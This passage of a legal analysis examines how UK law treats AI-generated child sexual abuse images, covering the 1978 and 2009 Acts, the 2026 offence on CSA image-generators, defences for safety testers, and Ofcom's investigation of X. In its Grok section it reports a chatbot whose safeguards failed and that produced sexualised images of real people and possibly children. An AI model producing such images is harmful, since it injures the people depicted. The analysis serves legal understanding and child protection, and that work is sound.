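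A case that begins with a guilty plea can still become a precedent. Bowden pleaded guilty after the trial judge rejected his legal argument, but he appealed, and the Court of Appeal's reasoned judgment is the binding authority. Nelson's case does not appear to have produced such a judgment, and the Crown Prosecution Service does not cite the case in its guidance on these offences.

The police were nevertheless right about the law. Under legislation in force since July 2008, an unrealistic image derived from a photograph of a real child can count as an indecent photograph. Nelson's case is a useful example of how to prove the link between the image and the photograph. A future defendant could argue that a figure built with 3D software is too far removed from the original photograph to be derived from it, though the words "other image" and "of whatever nature" would make that difficult.

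The case also shows that the 1978 Act can cover an unrealistic image if it is derived from a photograph. A teenager who uses an AI program to turn a classmate's photograph into an indecent cartoon, for example, could face a charge under the Act. A lawyer who considered only how realistic the cartoon was would miss that charge. Summaries of the law often leave out derived images. YJLC says that all realistic AI-generated material is treated as pseudo-photographs and all unrealistic material as prohibited images, and Childlight divides the images in much the same way.

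### Is every AI-generated image derived from photographs?

Nelson's images came from particular photographs by way of a digital model. An AI image generator also produces images from a model built from photographs, though it may use millions of them. A prosecutor might therefore argue that everything the generator produces is derived from its training photographs.

The argument would add nothing where an image looks like a photograph, because the image would already be a pseudo-photograph and section 7(4A) would not apply. It matters for cartoons, drawings and obvious computer renderings. If the argument succeeded, an AI-generated cartoon of an imaginary child would count as an indecent photograph.

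The wording of section 7(4A) gives the argument some support, because it allows for a combination of sources and for electronic means of any kind, and sets no minimum contribution from each photograph. The numbers inside the model would also have been different if its developers had trained it on other pictures.

But "derived from the whole or part of a photograph" most naturally means that something in the image came from a photograph that someone could in principle identify. If Nelson had used a different child's school photograph, his figure would have had a different face. If a developer removed one photograph from a training collection of millions, the model's pictures would normally look much the same, and it is hard to say which part of that photograph any of them came from.

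The broad reading would also extend section 7(4A) too far. The section does not require the source photograph to show a child, so images from a model trained on photographs of adults, buildings and landscapes would count as derived too. A similar argument would apply to drawings by an artist who learned to draw faces by studying photographs, yet Ost and Antoniou both treat freehand drawings as outside the provision.

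More recent legislation gives modest support to the same conclusion. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the new offence covering CSA image-generators refers to prohibited images as well as to photographs and pseudo-photographs. If every picture from a model trained on photographs were a photograph in law, such a model could never produce a prohibited image. The support is only modest because the offence also covers programs that were not trained on photographs, and an Act of 2026 is weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 2008.

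Under this reading, possessing an AI-generated cartoon would carry up to five years in prison instead of three, and the prosecution would have to prove only that it was indecent, not that it met the narrower test in the 2009 Act. Making the cartoon would become an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. The same cartoon drawn by hand would stay under the 2009 Act. These consequences would give a court good reason to reject this reading of a criminal statute if another reading were also reasonable.

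Treating the training collection as the source would also erase the distinction the police were trying to draw in Nelson's case. They separated images linked to a particular photograph from images without such a link, partly because the photograph might lead them to a child in danger. If the whole collection counted, every image from the same generator would have that link, whether it showed a customer's daughter or no real child.

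A narrower reading would still cover many AI-generated images. If a user supplies a child's photograph and the program turns it into a cartoon, the cartoon is plainly derived from the photograph. The same should be true if a model recognisably reproduces one of its training photographs, or if somebody has adapted the model with a small set of pictures of one child so that it copies her likeness. Even if no single picture in that set determines whose face appears, the set does, and the Act allows for images derived from a combination of pictures.

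The hardest case is a model adapted with a large collection of abuse photographs of many different children. The photographs would strongly influence the model's images, but perhaps none of the children would be recognisable in them. Proof that the model was trained on those photographs would not show which photograph, or combination of them, a particular cartoon came from. Without that evidence, the cartoon would remain a prohibited image under the criteria in Nelson's case.

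## Drawings and cartoons: the Hoque case and the 2009 offence

If a wholly synthetic image does not look like a photograph, the 1978 Act does not cover it. Possessing it may still be an offence under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which has prohibited possession of a "prohibited image of a child" since 6 April 2010. The prosecution must prove more than under the 1978 Act, and the maximum sentence is three years.

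### Robul Hoque's two convictions

In June 2012 police searched Robul Hoque's home in Middlesbrough and seized 288 still and 99 moving images in the style of Japanese comics (manga) and animation (anime). CBLDF, an American organisation that defends comics in court, reports in *UK Man Pleads Guilty to Possessing Illegal Manga* (2014) that none of the images showed a real person and that prosecutors charged Hoque over 20 of them. He first pleaded not guilty, then admitted ten counts of possessing prohibited images.

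In October 2014, Teesside Crown Court gave Hoque a nine-month prison sentence, suspended for two years. *U.K. Man Sentenced for Prohibited Images of 'Manga' Children* (Loveridge, 2014) reports that he was believed to be the first man in the country to face court solely over manga and anime images.

Hoque's lawyer, Richard Bennett, argued that the images were cartoons and that legal pornography sites offered them. Neither point is a defence, because Parliament created the offence to cover cartoons, and a person who knows what an image shows cannot rely on a mistaken belief that it is legal. Bennett also said that every manga and anime fan should treat the case as a warning.

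Hoque pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the drawings met the definition. His case therefore tested very little, although Romano reported in *A man's manga collection got him convicted on child porn charges* that people saw it as a test case.

Hoque's earlier conviction is more relevant to the 1978 Act. In 2008, long before AI image generators were available, a court convicted him of making indecent pseudo-photographs of fictional children on a computer. He received community service and sex offender treatment. Although the conviction is not a precedent, it is better evidence of how the Act works in practice than Thomas Rowley's case, in which the AI-generated images were only part of a larger collection.

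Romano describes the pictures in the 2008 case as digital artwork, which leaves some doubt about how much they looked like photographs. If they had not counted as pseudo-photographs, Hoque could lawfully have kept them, because the 2009 offence did not yet exist.

### What makes an image "prohibited"

An image is prohibited only if it meets all three conditions in section 62, which the statute sets out in its chapter on *Images of children*:

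- It is pornographic, meaning that its nature makes it reasonable to assume that somebody produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal.
- Its content is on a closed list. It must either focus solely or principally on intimate parts of a child's body, or portray one of six kinds of sexual act that involve a child or take place in front of one.
- It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

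The jury decides whether an image is pornographic by looking at the image, and at its context if it belongs to a series. An image that would be pornographic on its own may not be if it is part of a story. The explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* give the example of a mainstream or documentary film. The jury considers the series as the police find it in the defendant's possession, so a reader who saved a single page of a comic may be unable to rely on the rest of the story. The same applies to most AI-generated pictures, because people tend to produce them one at a time.

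The content list excludes many pictures that would be indecent if they were photographs. Ost thinks a picture of a child's whole unclothed body should fall outside the list, because it does not focus on the listed body parts. She is less sure about partly clothed figures and worries that jurors will have to search such pictures for a sexual meaning.

The third condition probably excludes very little. The Crown Prosecution Service treats "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples of obscenity and gives "obscene" its dictionary meaning. Ost points out that almost any picture that meets the other two conditions will disgust a jury. In 2009 the Conservative MP Edward Garnier similarly complained to a Commons committee that "disgusting" was simply an emotive word. The justice minister Maria Eagle replied that Parliament had accepted the same formula a year earlier for extreme pornography.

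### Imaginary children

Section 65 of the 2009 Act covers still or moving images made by any means, and data that a computer can convert into an image. As in the 1978 Act, a child is a person under 18, and a similar rule covers images that give the impression that the person shown is a child. Unlike the 1978 Act, it expressly includes images of imaginary people and imaginary children.

Eagle told the committee that the rule about impressions was deliberately close to the one in the 1978 Act, because the courts already knew it. She included figures with some non-childlike features because offenders might add antennae or animal ears and then claim the figure was not a child. Melon Farmers' *UK Parliament Watch* (2009), a page on an anti-censorship website, reproduces the debate.

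### Films, defences and penalties

Section 63 excludes images in a recording of a classified work, which in practice means a film or other video with a certificate from the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC). Someone who owns a certified animated film therefore does not commit the offence, whatever the film shows. The exclusion does not cover a clip or still that someone appears to have extracted mainly for sexual arousal. It also does not cover an altered version of the film, so a person who used AI to change a scene could not rely on the original certificate. Printed comics have no equivalent exclusion.

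Section 64 gives a defendant the same three defences that apply to simple possession of an indecent photograph: legitimate reason, lack of knowledge, and not keeping an unrequested image for an unreasonable time. The legitimate reason defence helps a researcher who studies AI-generated cartoons, but would not help her against a charge of making a photorealistic image. Ost proposed a further defence for people who could prove that an image was completely fabricated, but the Act does not include it.

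The three-year maximum in section 66 applies in the Crown Court. Section 67 gives the police the same powers of search, seizure and forfeiture as they have for indecent photographs. Section 68 brings in special rules for internet companies, including limited exemptions when they only transmit, cache or host other people's material. A company whose program generated the image would find it harder to argue that its role was passive.

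As with the 1978 Act, the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution. A conviction also automatically bars the offender from working with children. However, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, offenders have to register with the police only if they are adults and are sentenced to at least two years in prison, so Hoque's 2014 sentence was too short to require registration.

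### Possession and publication

Section 62 applies only to possession, so drawing or generating a prohibited image is not a separate offence, though the person who makes it will usually possess it once they have saved it. Publishing it is an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959 if it meets that Act's deprave-and-corrupt test. In *R v Perrin* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that material on a foreign website is published when somebody accesses it in this country. Ost notes that the publisher can still be prosecuted only if they are within the jurisdiction, so the 1959 Act is of little use against a seller who stays abroad.

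It is less clear whether viewing an image online counts as possession. The Liberal Democrat MP Jenny Willott raised the point with Keir Starmer, then Director of Public Prosecutions. The Register's *UK 'bad' pics ban to stretch?* (2009) called his answer "odd, ambiguous". Willott thought he meant that watching a streamed image would probably be illegal, but she could not see how, since the viewer never has a copy. When Garnier later asked ministers to clarify what they meant by possession, Eagle called out, "Downloading."

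That leaves a gap for people who use an online image generator. The prosecution can charge a user with making a photorealistic indecent image even if the user never saved it, but for a cartoon it has to prove possession. If the service keeps past pictures in the user's account, a court could well find that the user possesses them. If the picture disappears when the page closes, the prosecution has a much weaker case.

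### Why the government wanted a new offence

The Home Office opened a consultation on 2 April 2007, jointly with the Scottish Executive and the Northern Ireland Office. It offered three options: amend the 1978 Act, create a separate offence, or do nothing. *Tightening the law on child sex abuse images* (Home Office, 2007) records that the government preferred a separate offence with a three-year maximum sentence.

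The release gave several reasons. Police and children's organisations were finding more of these images, often beside illegal photographs, but the police had no power to confiscate them. Offenders could use cartoons to groom children for abuse. They could also convert photographs of real abuse into a format that was legal to possess.

The last reason was the strongest because it involved real victims, but Parliament had dealt with that problem before the Bill appeared, when it added derived images to the 1978 Act. Ost found it hard to see why the government still relied on this reason. *Picture perfect*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that the 2008 amendment still seemed to leave out cartoons and computer-generated images that did not come from a photograph.

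By then the government had narrowed its proposal. Its 2008 response to the consultation added the requirement that images be obscene, so that possessing material that was lawful to publish would not be an offence. The Ministry of Justice's announcement of the plan, *UK To Make All Obscene Images Of Children Illegal*, quoted Eagle as saying that the offence targeted obscene and "often very realistic" images and was not about criminalising art.

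Critics then asked why the Bill dealt with possession if publication was already illegal. Eagle answered that the images were now distributed mainly over the internet, so the government could control them only by prosecuting the people who possessed them. The explanatory notes to the Bill, which Ost quotes, made the same point about publishers abroad.

### Objections from comics creators

In March 2009 comics writers and artists formed the Comic Book Alliance to campaign against the wording. Their main example was *Lost Girls*, an erotic graphic novel written by Alan Moore, in which some characters have sexual experiences when they are above the age of consent but below 18. The Independent's *Graphic artists condemn plans to ban erotic comics* reports that the novelist Neil Gaiman supported the campaign and called the law "a huge blunt weapon".

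Others complained that the Bill was unclear. Adam Grose, a comics creator and publisher, said in an interview that it needed "plain English" because the police would otherwise decide what it meant (downthetubes' *justice bill petition opposition mounts*). According to downthetubes, the Alliance wanted the Act to state expressly that innocent creators and owners of comics could not be prosecuted.

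The Ministry of Justice replied that it did not intend to criminalise the art industry or pornographic cartoons generally. Dunt's *Comic artists take on the government* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the offence targeted material "at the extreme end of the spectrum".

A ministry's intentions do not limit a statute, and Parliament did not add the exemption the Alliance wanted. The rule about stories gives comics readers better protection. Someone who owns the whole of *Lost Girls* can argue that it is a literary work rather than something produced mainly to arouse, but that is harder to argue for an openly erotic book than for *Watchmen*, another Moore book that campaigners feared for.

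The BBFC also said, in its response to the consultation, that some drawings and pottery from ancient Greece and Rome might meet the definition, and that their makers may well have intended them to arouse. It proposed a defence of public good. The government said that the legitimate-reason defence would protect genuine works of art, but Ost observes that the explanatory notes describe that defence only in terms of a person's "legitimate business". A museum should have little trouble using the defence, but a private collector would be less certain of an acquittal.

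### Objections from civil libertarians

Garnier objected on privacy grounds. He imagined a man who drew such pictures, kept them in a drawer and showed them to nobody. He said the drawings, however revolting, harmed no one, so the offence should be publication, meaning showing an image to somebody else. Eagle asked whether he would say the same if the man used the drawings to groom a child. Garnier replied that showing a drawing to a child would be publication.

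Eagle also answered that the authorities would hardly ever learn of such a man, and that prosecuting him would require the Director's consent. Garnier pointed out that police might search his house for drugs or stolen goods and find the drawings by accident. Garnier had the stronger argument, because the difficulty of detecting an offence does not justify creating it. Starmer had already told the committee that a pornographic scribble on a piece of paper would probably be covered. Garnier's example is less far-fetched now that a person can generate thousands of pictures alone on a computer that the police may later search for another reason.

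Willott was concerned that a drawn figure's age can't be checked and that Japanese drawing styles often leave it unclear. She proposed removing the rule that a figure counts as a child if that is the predominant impression. Eagle refused because people who advertised "legal child pornography" would exploit any gap. That explains why the rule exists, but an honest reader of manga still has to guess whether a jury would see a particular figure as a child.

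Willott also objected that Parliament was legislating without evidence. The government had admitted in the consultation paper that it knew of no specific research linking these images to offences against children. Willott feared that some people might even use the images as a release, in which case a ban could increase the risk. Another MP, Madeleine Moon, who had worked with abused children, answered that abusers usually build up to assault from lesser forms of gratification. Willott accepted that this was true of abusers, but not of everyone who looks at such images.

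Eagle replied that the lack of proof of harm "to specific children at this minute" was no reason to leave a loophole. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the definition too broad and criticised the government for providing no concrete evidence that the offence was needed. The government maintained that the offence was a proportionate way to prevent crime and protect morals and the rights of others.

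Melon Farmers predicted that the law would ruin many innocent lives, while the government expected few prosecutions. The government appears to have been right about comics at least. The first reported case solely about manga and anime came more than four years after the offence took effect, and the defendant had a previous conviction. But Hoque was convicted for drawings alone, so the critics were right that the offence would also reach people who had no photographs of real children.

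### Four AI images

Suppose a man has four pictures on his laptop that he generated with AI. The first is photorealistic, indecent and wholly synthetic. The second is a cartoon that meets the three conditions in section 62 and has no source photograph. The third is an indecent cartoon he made from a photograph of a neighbour's child. The fourth is photorealistic and shows a child who does not exist, fully dressed, eating an ice cream.

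| Image | Category | Maximum for making it | Maximum for possessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic and indecent | Pseudo-photograph | 10 years | 5 years |
| Cartoon with no source photograph | Prohibited image | No separate offence | 3 years |
| Cartoon made from a real child's photograph | Derived image, which counts as a photograph | 10 years | 5 years |
| Photorealistic and innocent | None | No offence | No offence |

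The cartoon with no source is illegal to possess only if it meets all three conditions, so the man could lawfully keep it if it were indecent but its content were not on the closed list. The cartoon of the neighbour's child only has to be indecent, provided the prosecution can prove that he made it from a photograph.

In practice, the gap between the sentences can be wider than the gap between the maximums. According to Reeds Solicitors' *AI-Generated Indecent Images and UK Criminal Law*, the one-year starting point for possessing Category A material applies even to a single image and a first offence, while a single prohibited image may lead only to a community order.

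### A higher threshold and a lower penalty

The consultation paper based both differences on the involvement of real children. It said the maximum sentence should be lower because cartoons and drawings "do not harm real children in the same way" as indecent photographs. It said the threshold should be higher because the material causing concern showed serious abuse, whereas mere indecency was the right test for photographs, "where real children are, or appear to be, involved".

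This makes sense for a photograph of a real child. Even a mildly indecent picture can wrong the child in it, so the law does not need to require extreme content. A drawing of an imaginary child does not wrong a real child in this way, so the government had to justify the 2009 offence by how extreme the content was and what people might do with it.

Parliament left photorealistic images of children who do not exist with the photographs, although on that reasoning they belong with the cartoons. Eagle reminded the committee that the existing law already included "computer-generated images that appear to be photographs". Making a mildly indecent synthetic image can therefore carry a maximum sentence of ten years, while the maximum for possessing the most extreme cartoon is three.

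Eagle thought cartoons could be a particularly powerful grooming tool, because children know and trust cartoon characters. If grooming were the main reason the 1978 Act treats synthetic images as it does, there would be no obvious case for punishing cartoons less severely.

The words "or appear to be" suggest a better explanation: the difficulty of proof that Akdeniz identified in 1997. A photorealistic image might be a record of a real child's abuse, but nobody is likely to mistake a cartoon with no source photograph for one. This difficulty is a good reason to cover all photorealistic images, but a weaker reason for a ten-year maximum where the defendant's own records prove that no child was involved.

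Better software has also made the distinction more important. In 2008 and 2009 ministers expected the new offence to deal with computer-generated images that fell just short of looking like photographs. AI programs can now produce the same scenes with photographic realism, so these images fall under the 1978 Act, which has a lower threshold and higher penalties, even though they show no real child.

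## The software itself: the 2026 offence and the Grok incident

The man with four AI images on his laptop may also have the program that made them. The police can charge him over the illegal images, but is having the program also a crime?

The software itself is probably not illegal under the 1978 Act, even if somebody adapted it specifically to produce abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 will make such programs illegal once it is in force. It will not usually apply to general-purpose programs that some people misuse, such as the chatbot Grok, so the rules for those come mainly from the Online Safety Act 2023.

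### Is a model "capable of conversion" into an image?

Under section 7(9) of the 1978 Act, an indecent pseudo-photograph includes stored data that is "capable of conversion" into one. The Act needs this rule because an image file is only a string of numbers until a computer displays it. An AI model is also a string of numbers that a computer can use to produce a picture. If the rule applied to models, anyone who kept a model that could produce an indecent image of a child might possess an indecent pseudo-photograph.

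The wording does not limit how the conversion happens or require the data to look like a picture. An encrypted image file looks like nonsense until somebody enters the password, but it is plainly capable of conversion. A prosecutor could argue that a model needs a written request in the same way that an encrypted file needs a password.

But a password only unlocks a picture that is already in the file, whereas a request to an image generator helps determine what the picture shows. The same model can produce a lighthouse for one user and a birthday cake for another. The model is also far too small to store the pictures it was trained on. A four-gigabyte model trained on 400 million pictures would have ten bytes for each one, which is enough to store a ten-letter word but not a picture. "Conversion" normally means changing something's form, and most of the pictures a model can produce were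 never in it in any form.

The prosecutor's reading would also criminalise too many people. Someone who downloads an ordinary image generator to design birthday cards may have a file that could produce an indecent image if its safeguards failed. Since downloading counts as making, anyone who knew the file could do this could be guilty of an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. A court would want to avoid that result, and the ordinary meaning of "conversion" allows it to.

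The government has taken the narrower view. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that models adapted to produce abuse images "are not currently illegal", and the law firm Osborne Clarke agrees in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). A government department cannot decide what the 1978 Act means, but the new offence would be strange if models already counted as pseudo-photographs. Making a model to produce abuse images will carry up to five years in prison, half the existing maximum for making a pseudo-photograph.

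There may be an exception for a model that has memorised a particular photograph. If a model reliably reproduces one of the abuse photographs used to train it, the file contains the information needed to rebuild that photograph, and the request does little more than select it. The equivalent rule for photographs, in section 7(4), would then fit fairly well. To prove this, the prosecution would probably need an investigator to reproduce the photograph. But the argument depends on a photograph of a real child, so it would not help the prosecution if the model produces only wholly synthetic images.

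### What section 46A prohibits

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds sections 46A to 46C to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 46A makes it an offence to:

- make or adapt a thing for use in creating CSA images, or in facilitating their creation
- possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so it covers both a model file on a disc and a website that runs the model for customers. The word "facilitating" extends the offence further. A file that works only by changing what another program produces could be a CSA image-generator, and so could a collection of pictures assembled to train one.

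The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months will also have to register with the police, whereas the threshold for possessing prohibited images is two years.

The offence uses existing definitions of an abuse image. A CSA image is either an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child under the 1978 Act, or a prohibited image under the 2009 Act that is not part of a classified film. Any doubt about whether the 1978 Act covers images of children who do not exist therefore carries over to the new offence.

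The doubt matters less here, because a model adapted to produce photorealistic abuse images of imaginary children would probably be a CSA image-generator whether or not those images are pseudo-photographs. If they are, the model is a CSA image-generator on that basis. If a court held that they were not, because they show no real child, the more extreme ones would still be prohibited images, since the 2009 Act expressly includes imaginary children.

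The Scottish version of the offence, in section 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, refers only to indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs. Unlike the versions for England and Wales and for Northern Ireland, it would not cover a program made solely to produce cartoons.

Another part of the same Act deals more directly with whether the people in an image have to exist. Since 6 November 2026 it has been an offence to possess or publish certain pornography in which a person is, or is pretending to be, under 16. According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the people shown only have to "appear, to a reasonable person, to be real". The offence may therefore cover some synthetic images that the 1978 Act does not, such as one of a figure who looks 30 playing a child. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication.

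### "Made or adapted for use"

Almost any capable image generator could produce an illegal image if its safeguards failed. Section 46A does not cover all of these generators, because it depends on what somebody made or adapted the program for.

The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 uses the same words in its definition of an offensive weapon. Those words don't cover an ordinary kitchen knife, which can injure someone but isn't made for that purpose, so the 1953 Act has a further category for ordinary articles that a person carries intending to cause injury. Section 46A has no equivalent category, so someone who downloads an ordinary image generator intending to make abuse images does not commit the new offence by possessing it. They become liable under the 1978 Act when they use it to make such an image.

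The clearest case is a model trained on large quantities of abuse imagery. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for training an image generator that way.

A model that copies one child's likeness is harder to judge. A parent might adapt a model to put their daughter into illustrations for a bedtime story. An offender could produce much the same file from similar photographs, so the file alone might not show which of them made it. The prosecution would need other evidence, such as a seller's description of the model or messages like those between Hugh Nelson and his customers.

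The Home Office has assured ordinary developers that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Like Lord Harris's assurance to parents in 1978, this is not in the Act, which has no exemption for developers. The words "for use" protect them instead, because a company that makes a program for illustrators has not made it for creating abuse images merely because it knows that some customers misuse it.

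A person falls between these cases if they remove all the safeguards from a general-purpose program and advertise that it will now produce anything. Abuse images are one of many things it can then produce, and section 46A does not expressly state whether creating them has to be the main purpose of the change. The section omits the phrase "solely or principally", which the 2009 Act uses in its test for pornography. This suggests that one purpose among several is enough. The prosecution would still have to prove that creating abuse images was a purpose of the change, not just a foreseeable result. The advertisement, and where the person posted it, could be important evidence.

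### Defences

The defendant has to prove any of the defences in the table, which come from sections 46A and 46B.

| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| The defendant did not know, or have cause to suspect, that it was a CSA image-generator | No | Yes | Yes |
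| The defendant acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant acted for the intelligence services, or for Ofcom's online safety functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The defence for crime prevention is wider than its equivalent in the 1978 Act, because the defendant does not have to prove that their conduct was necessary. A charity worker who keeps an adapted model to develop a way of detecting its output should be able to rely on this defence. However, there is no general defence of legitimate reason, so an academic studying such a model would have to show that the research was for one of the listed purposes.

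Unlike the 1978 and 2009 Acts, sections 46A to 46C do not require the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to a prosecution, so a suspect will lack even that limited safeguard.

### Websites, companies and managers

Section 46B exempts internet companies that only carry or temporarily store other people's data. It also exempts a website that hosts a generator uploaded by a user, such as a site for sharing AI models, as long as its operator did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. If a charity reported the file and the operator left it up for a month, the exemption would no longer apply. A company that builds an illegal generator and runs it for customers could not use the exemption, because it does much more than store a user's file.

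The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies that act abroad, so an English company cannot avoid it by doing the work on a server in another country.

When a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty under section 46C. Connivance usually means knowing what is going on and letting it continue, so a director who was merely careless should not be liable.

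Under section 250 of the 2026 Act, a company is also guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). If the head of engineering at a small company adapted a model for abuse images as part of a project they run, the company could be guilty even if its directors knew nothing about it. Companies have no specific defence, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes into force June 29* (2026), an article by the law firm Gordons.

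### Is section 72 in force?

Kingsley Napley and Gordons both wrote that the Act would take effect on 29 June 2026. That is the correct date for section 250, which both firms were writing about, but not for the Act as a whole.

Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, some provisions started on the day of Royal Assent, 29 April, and others, including section 250, started automatically two months later. The rest start when ministers appoint a date in regulations. Section 72 is on neither of the first two lists, so it could not have started automatically on 29 June.

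The confusion is understandable, because ministers also made regulations that started some other provisions on the same day. TSO's *Daily List no. 126* (2026), a list of official publications, records them as "Commencement No.1", which suggests that more will follow. The law firm DWF's guide to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* emphasises that only certain provisions started that day, and does not list the offence on CSA image-generators among them. The government's legislation website still marked section 72 as prospective on 25 August, almost two months later.

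Section 72 was therefore not in force in late August 2026. Ministers have since brought other parts of the Act into force, and they can do the same with section 72 at fairly short notice. The Ministry of Justice published its guidance on the new pornography offences only three weeks before they took effect. Anyone advising on a CSA image-generator should first check whether later regulations have brought section 72 into force.

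The starting date matters most for people who make or sell generators, because they cannot be guilty of doing so before the offence existed. According to the Ministry of Justice's guidance, however, possession is "a continuing act", so anyone who already has the newly banned pornography must delete it before the law changes. By the same reasoning, someone with an adapted model on his laptop commits no offence under section 46A before the section comes into force, but will commit one if he still has the model on that day.

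### Guides to creating abuse images

The law on written guides had a similar gap. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. Its definition of abuse included offences under the 1978 Act, but not where they involved pseudo-photographs, so it might have been legal to possess a guide to generating realistic images of abuse. According to the Home Office's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found such guides on dark web forums in 2023.

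Section 75 of the 2026 Act removes the exception for pseudo-photographs and extends the offence to advice about creating prohibited images. The section still had no commencement date in August 2026.

Once section 75 is in force, a person could commit an offence by keeping instructions for creating a prohibited image, which can be a cartoon, even though creating one is not a separate crime. This is less odd in practice than it sounds, because the image the instructions produce is illegal to keep.

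Guides to building a CSA image-generator are a more practical problem. The Scottish version of the offence expressly covers them. The version for England and Wales refers to advice about creating the images and does not mention section 46A. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that telling someone how to build the generator is also telling them how to create the images. Why Parliament was explicit about this for Scotland but not for England and Wales is unclear.

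### Why safety testers needed protection

A company may have to ask its own image generator for an illegal image to find out whether the safeguards work. If the safeguards fail, the employee who sent the request has caused the generator to produce an indecent image.

Under *Smith and Jayson*, the employee's liability would depend on what they expected the test to produce. A tester who confidently expects a refusal may not have the knowledge that the offence of making requires. The risk of liability is greater if the tester suspects that the safeguards are weak, although that is when a test is most useful.

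The new crime prevention defence would not solve this problem because it applies only to charges under section 46A. It could protect a tester for keeping an adapted model, but not for using the model to produce an image. For that, the tester would have to rely on the narrower defence in the 1978 Act.

The government's answer is the technology testing defence. According to Briefly's news summary *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, the government plans to permit designated AI companies and child-safety organisations to examine models and check their safeguards. The models would include those behind ordinary chatbots and image generators as well as those that offenders have adapted.

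The Act only gives the Secretary of State a power to create this defence, so a company cannot rely on it until regulations cover both the company and what it is doing. The factsheet gives the example of permission to possess a CSA image-generator. That would help a charity examine a model the police had seized, but a developer testing its own general-purpose program needs protection for any images the test produces.

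### The Grok incident

Grok is an AI chatbot that people can use through an account on the social media platform X or as a standalone service. In early January 2026 there were reports that people were using the X account to create and share undressed images of people, and sexualised images of children that might amount to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X then announced measures to stop users editing pictures of people into explicit images. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, records that on 15 January Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal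 data, also opened an investigation.

Section 46A probably would not have applied even if it had been in force, because Grok is a general-purpose chatbot and these reports contain no evidence that anyone made or adapted it to create abuse images. Users who created illegal images could be guilty of making them under the 1978 Act, but the case against the operator would be uncertain.

Ofcom did not have to prove any of this. It was investigating whether X had assessed the risk that sexual deepfakes would spread on its platform, and had done enough to reduce it. A company can fail in that duty without wanting anybody to create an abuse image. This makes the Online Safety Act better suited than section 46A to a popular service with poor safeguards.

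The Act's scope was its weakness in this case. On 3 February Ofcom said that its investigation did not include xAI, which makes Grok, and that the law limited what it could do about illegal images created by standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)).

### What Ofcom has decided

Ofcom carried out further tests in February and March. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom's researchers were to use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. If a test produced an illegal image, they could rely on the defence for Ofcom staff in the 1978 Act. A charity running the same test at that time would have had no equivalent protection.

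On 14 October Ofcom began a new phase of its investigation, to decide whether X had met its duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. X had since changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented, but it does not say that those images showed children.

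Ofcom had not decided by mid-October whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X did, it will issue a provisional notice of contravention, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. X can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision.

The Grok incident is a poor test of the law on wholly synthetic images. Much of the concern was about edited pictures of real people, and the 1978 Act clearly covers realistic indecent images made from children's photographs. The Information Commissioner's Office has an interest in pictures of identifiable people, but data protection law offers little help with a picture of a child who does not exist.

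### How the law on chatbots is changing

The Online Safety Act applies to services that let users share content with each other, to search services and to services that publish or display pornography. Osborne Clarke explain that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, and not with each other
- it does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers
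- it does not generate pornographic content.

The result can depend on where a person creates an image. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated image posted on X like any other user content. If the user creates the same image in a private conversation with a standalone chatbot, the platform's duties may not apply. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images.

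The 2026 Act lets the Secretary of State change this by amending the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The amendments can extend the Online Safety Act's duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content, which would include a standalone chatbot. But the power does not itself place any duty on chatbot companies, and Osborne Clarke describe it as only laying the groundwork.

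Ofcom has proposed stricter rules for the services it already regulates. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026), the November 2026 proposals would require platforms to do more about CSAM, including AI-generated material, or face fines of up to 10% of global revenue.

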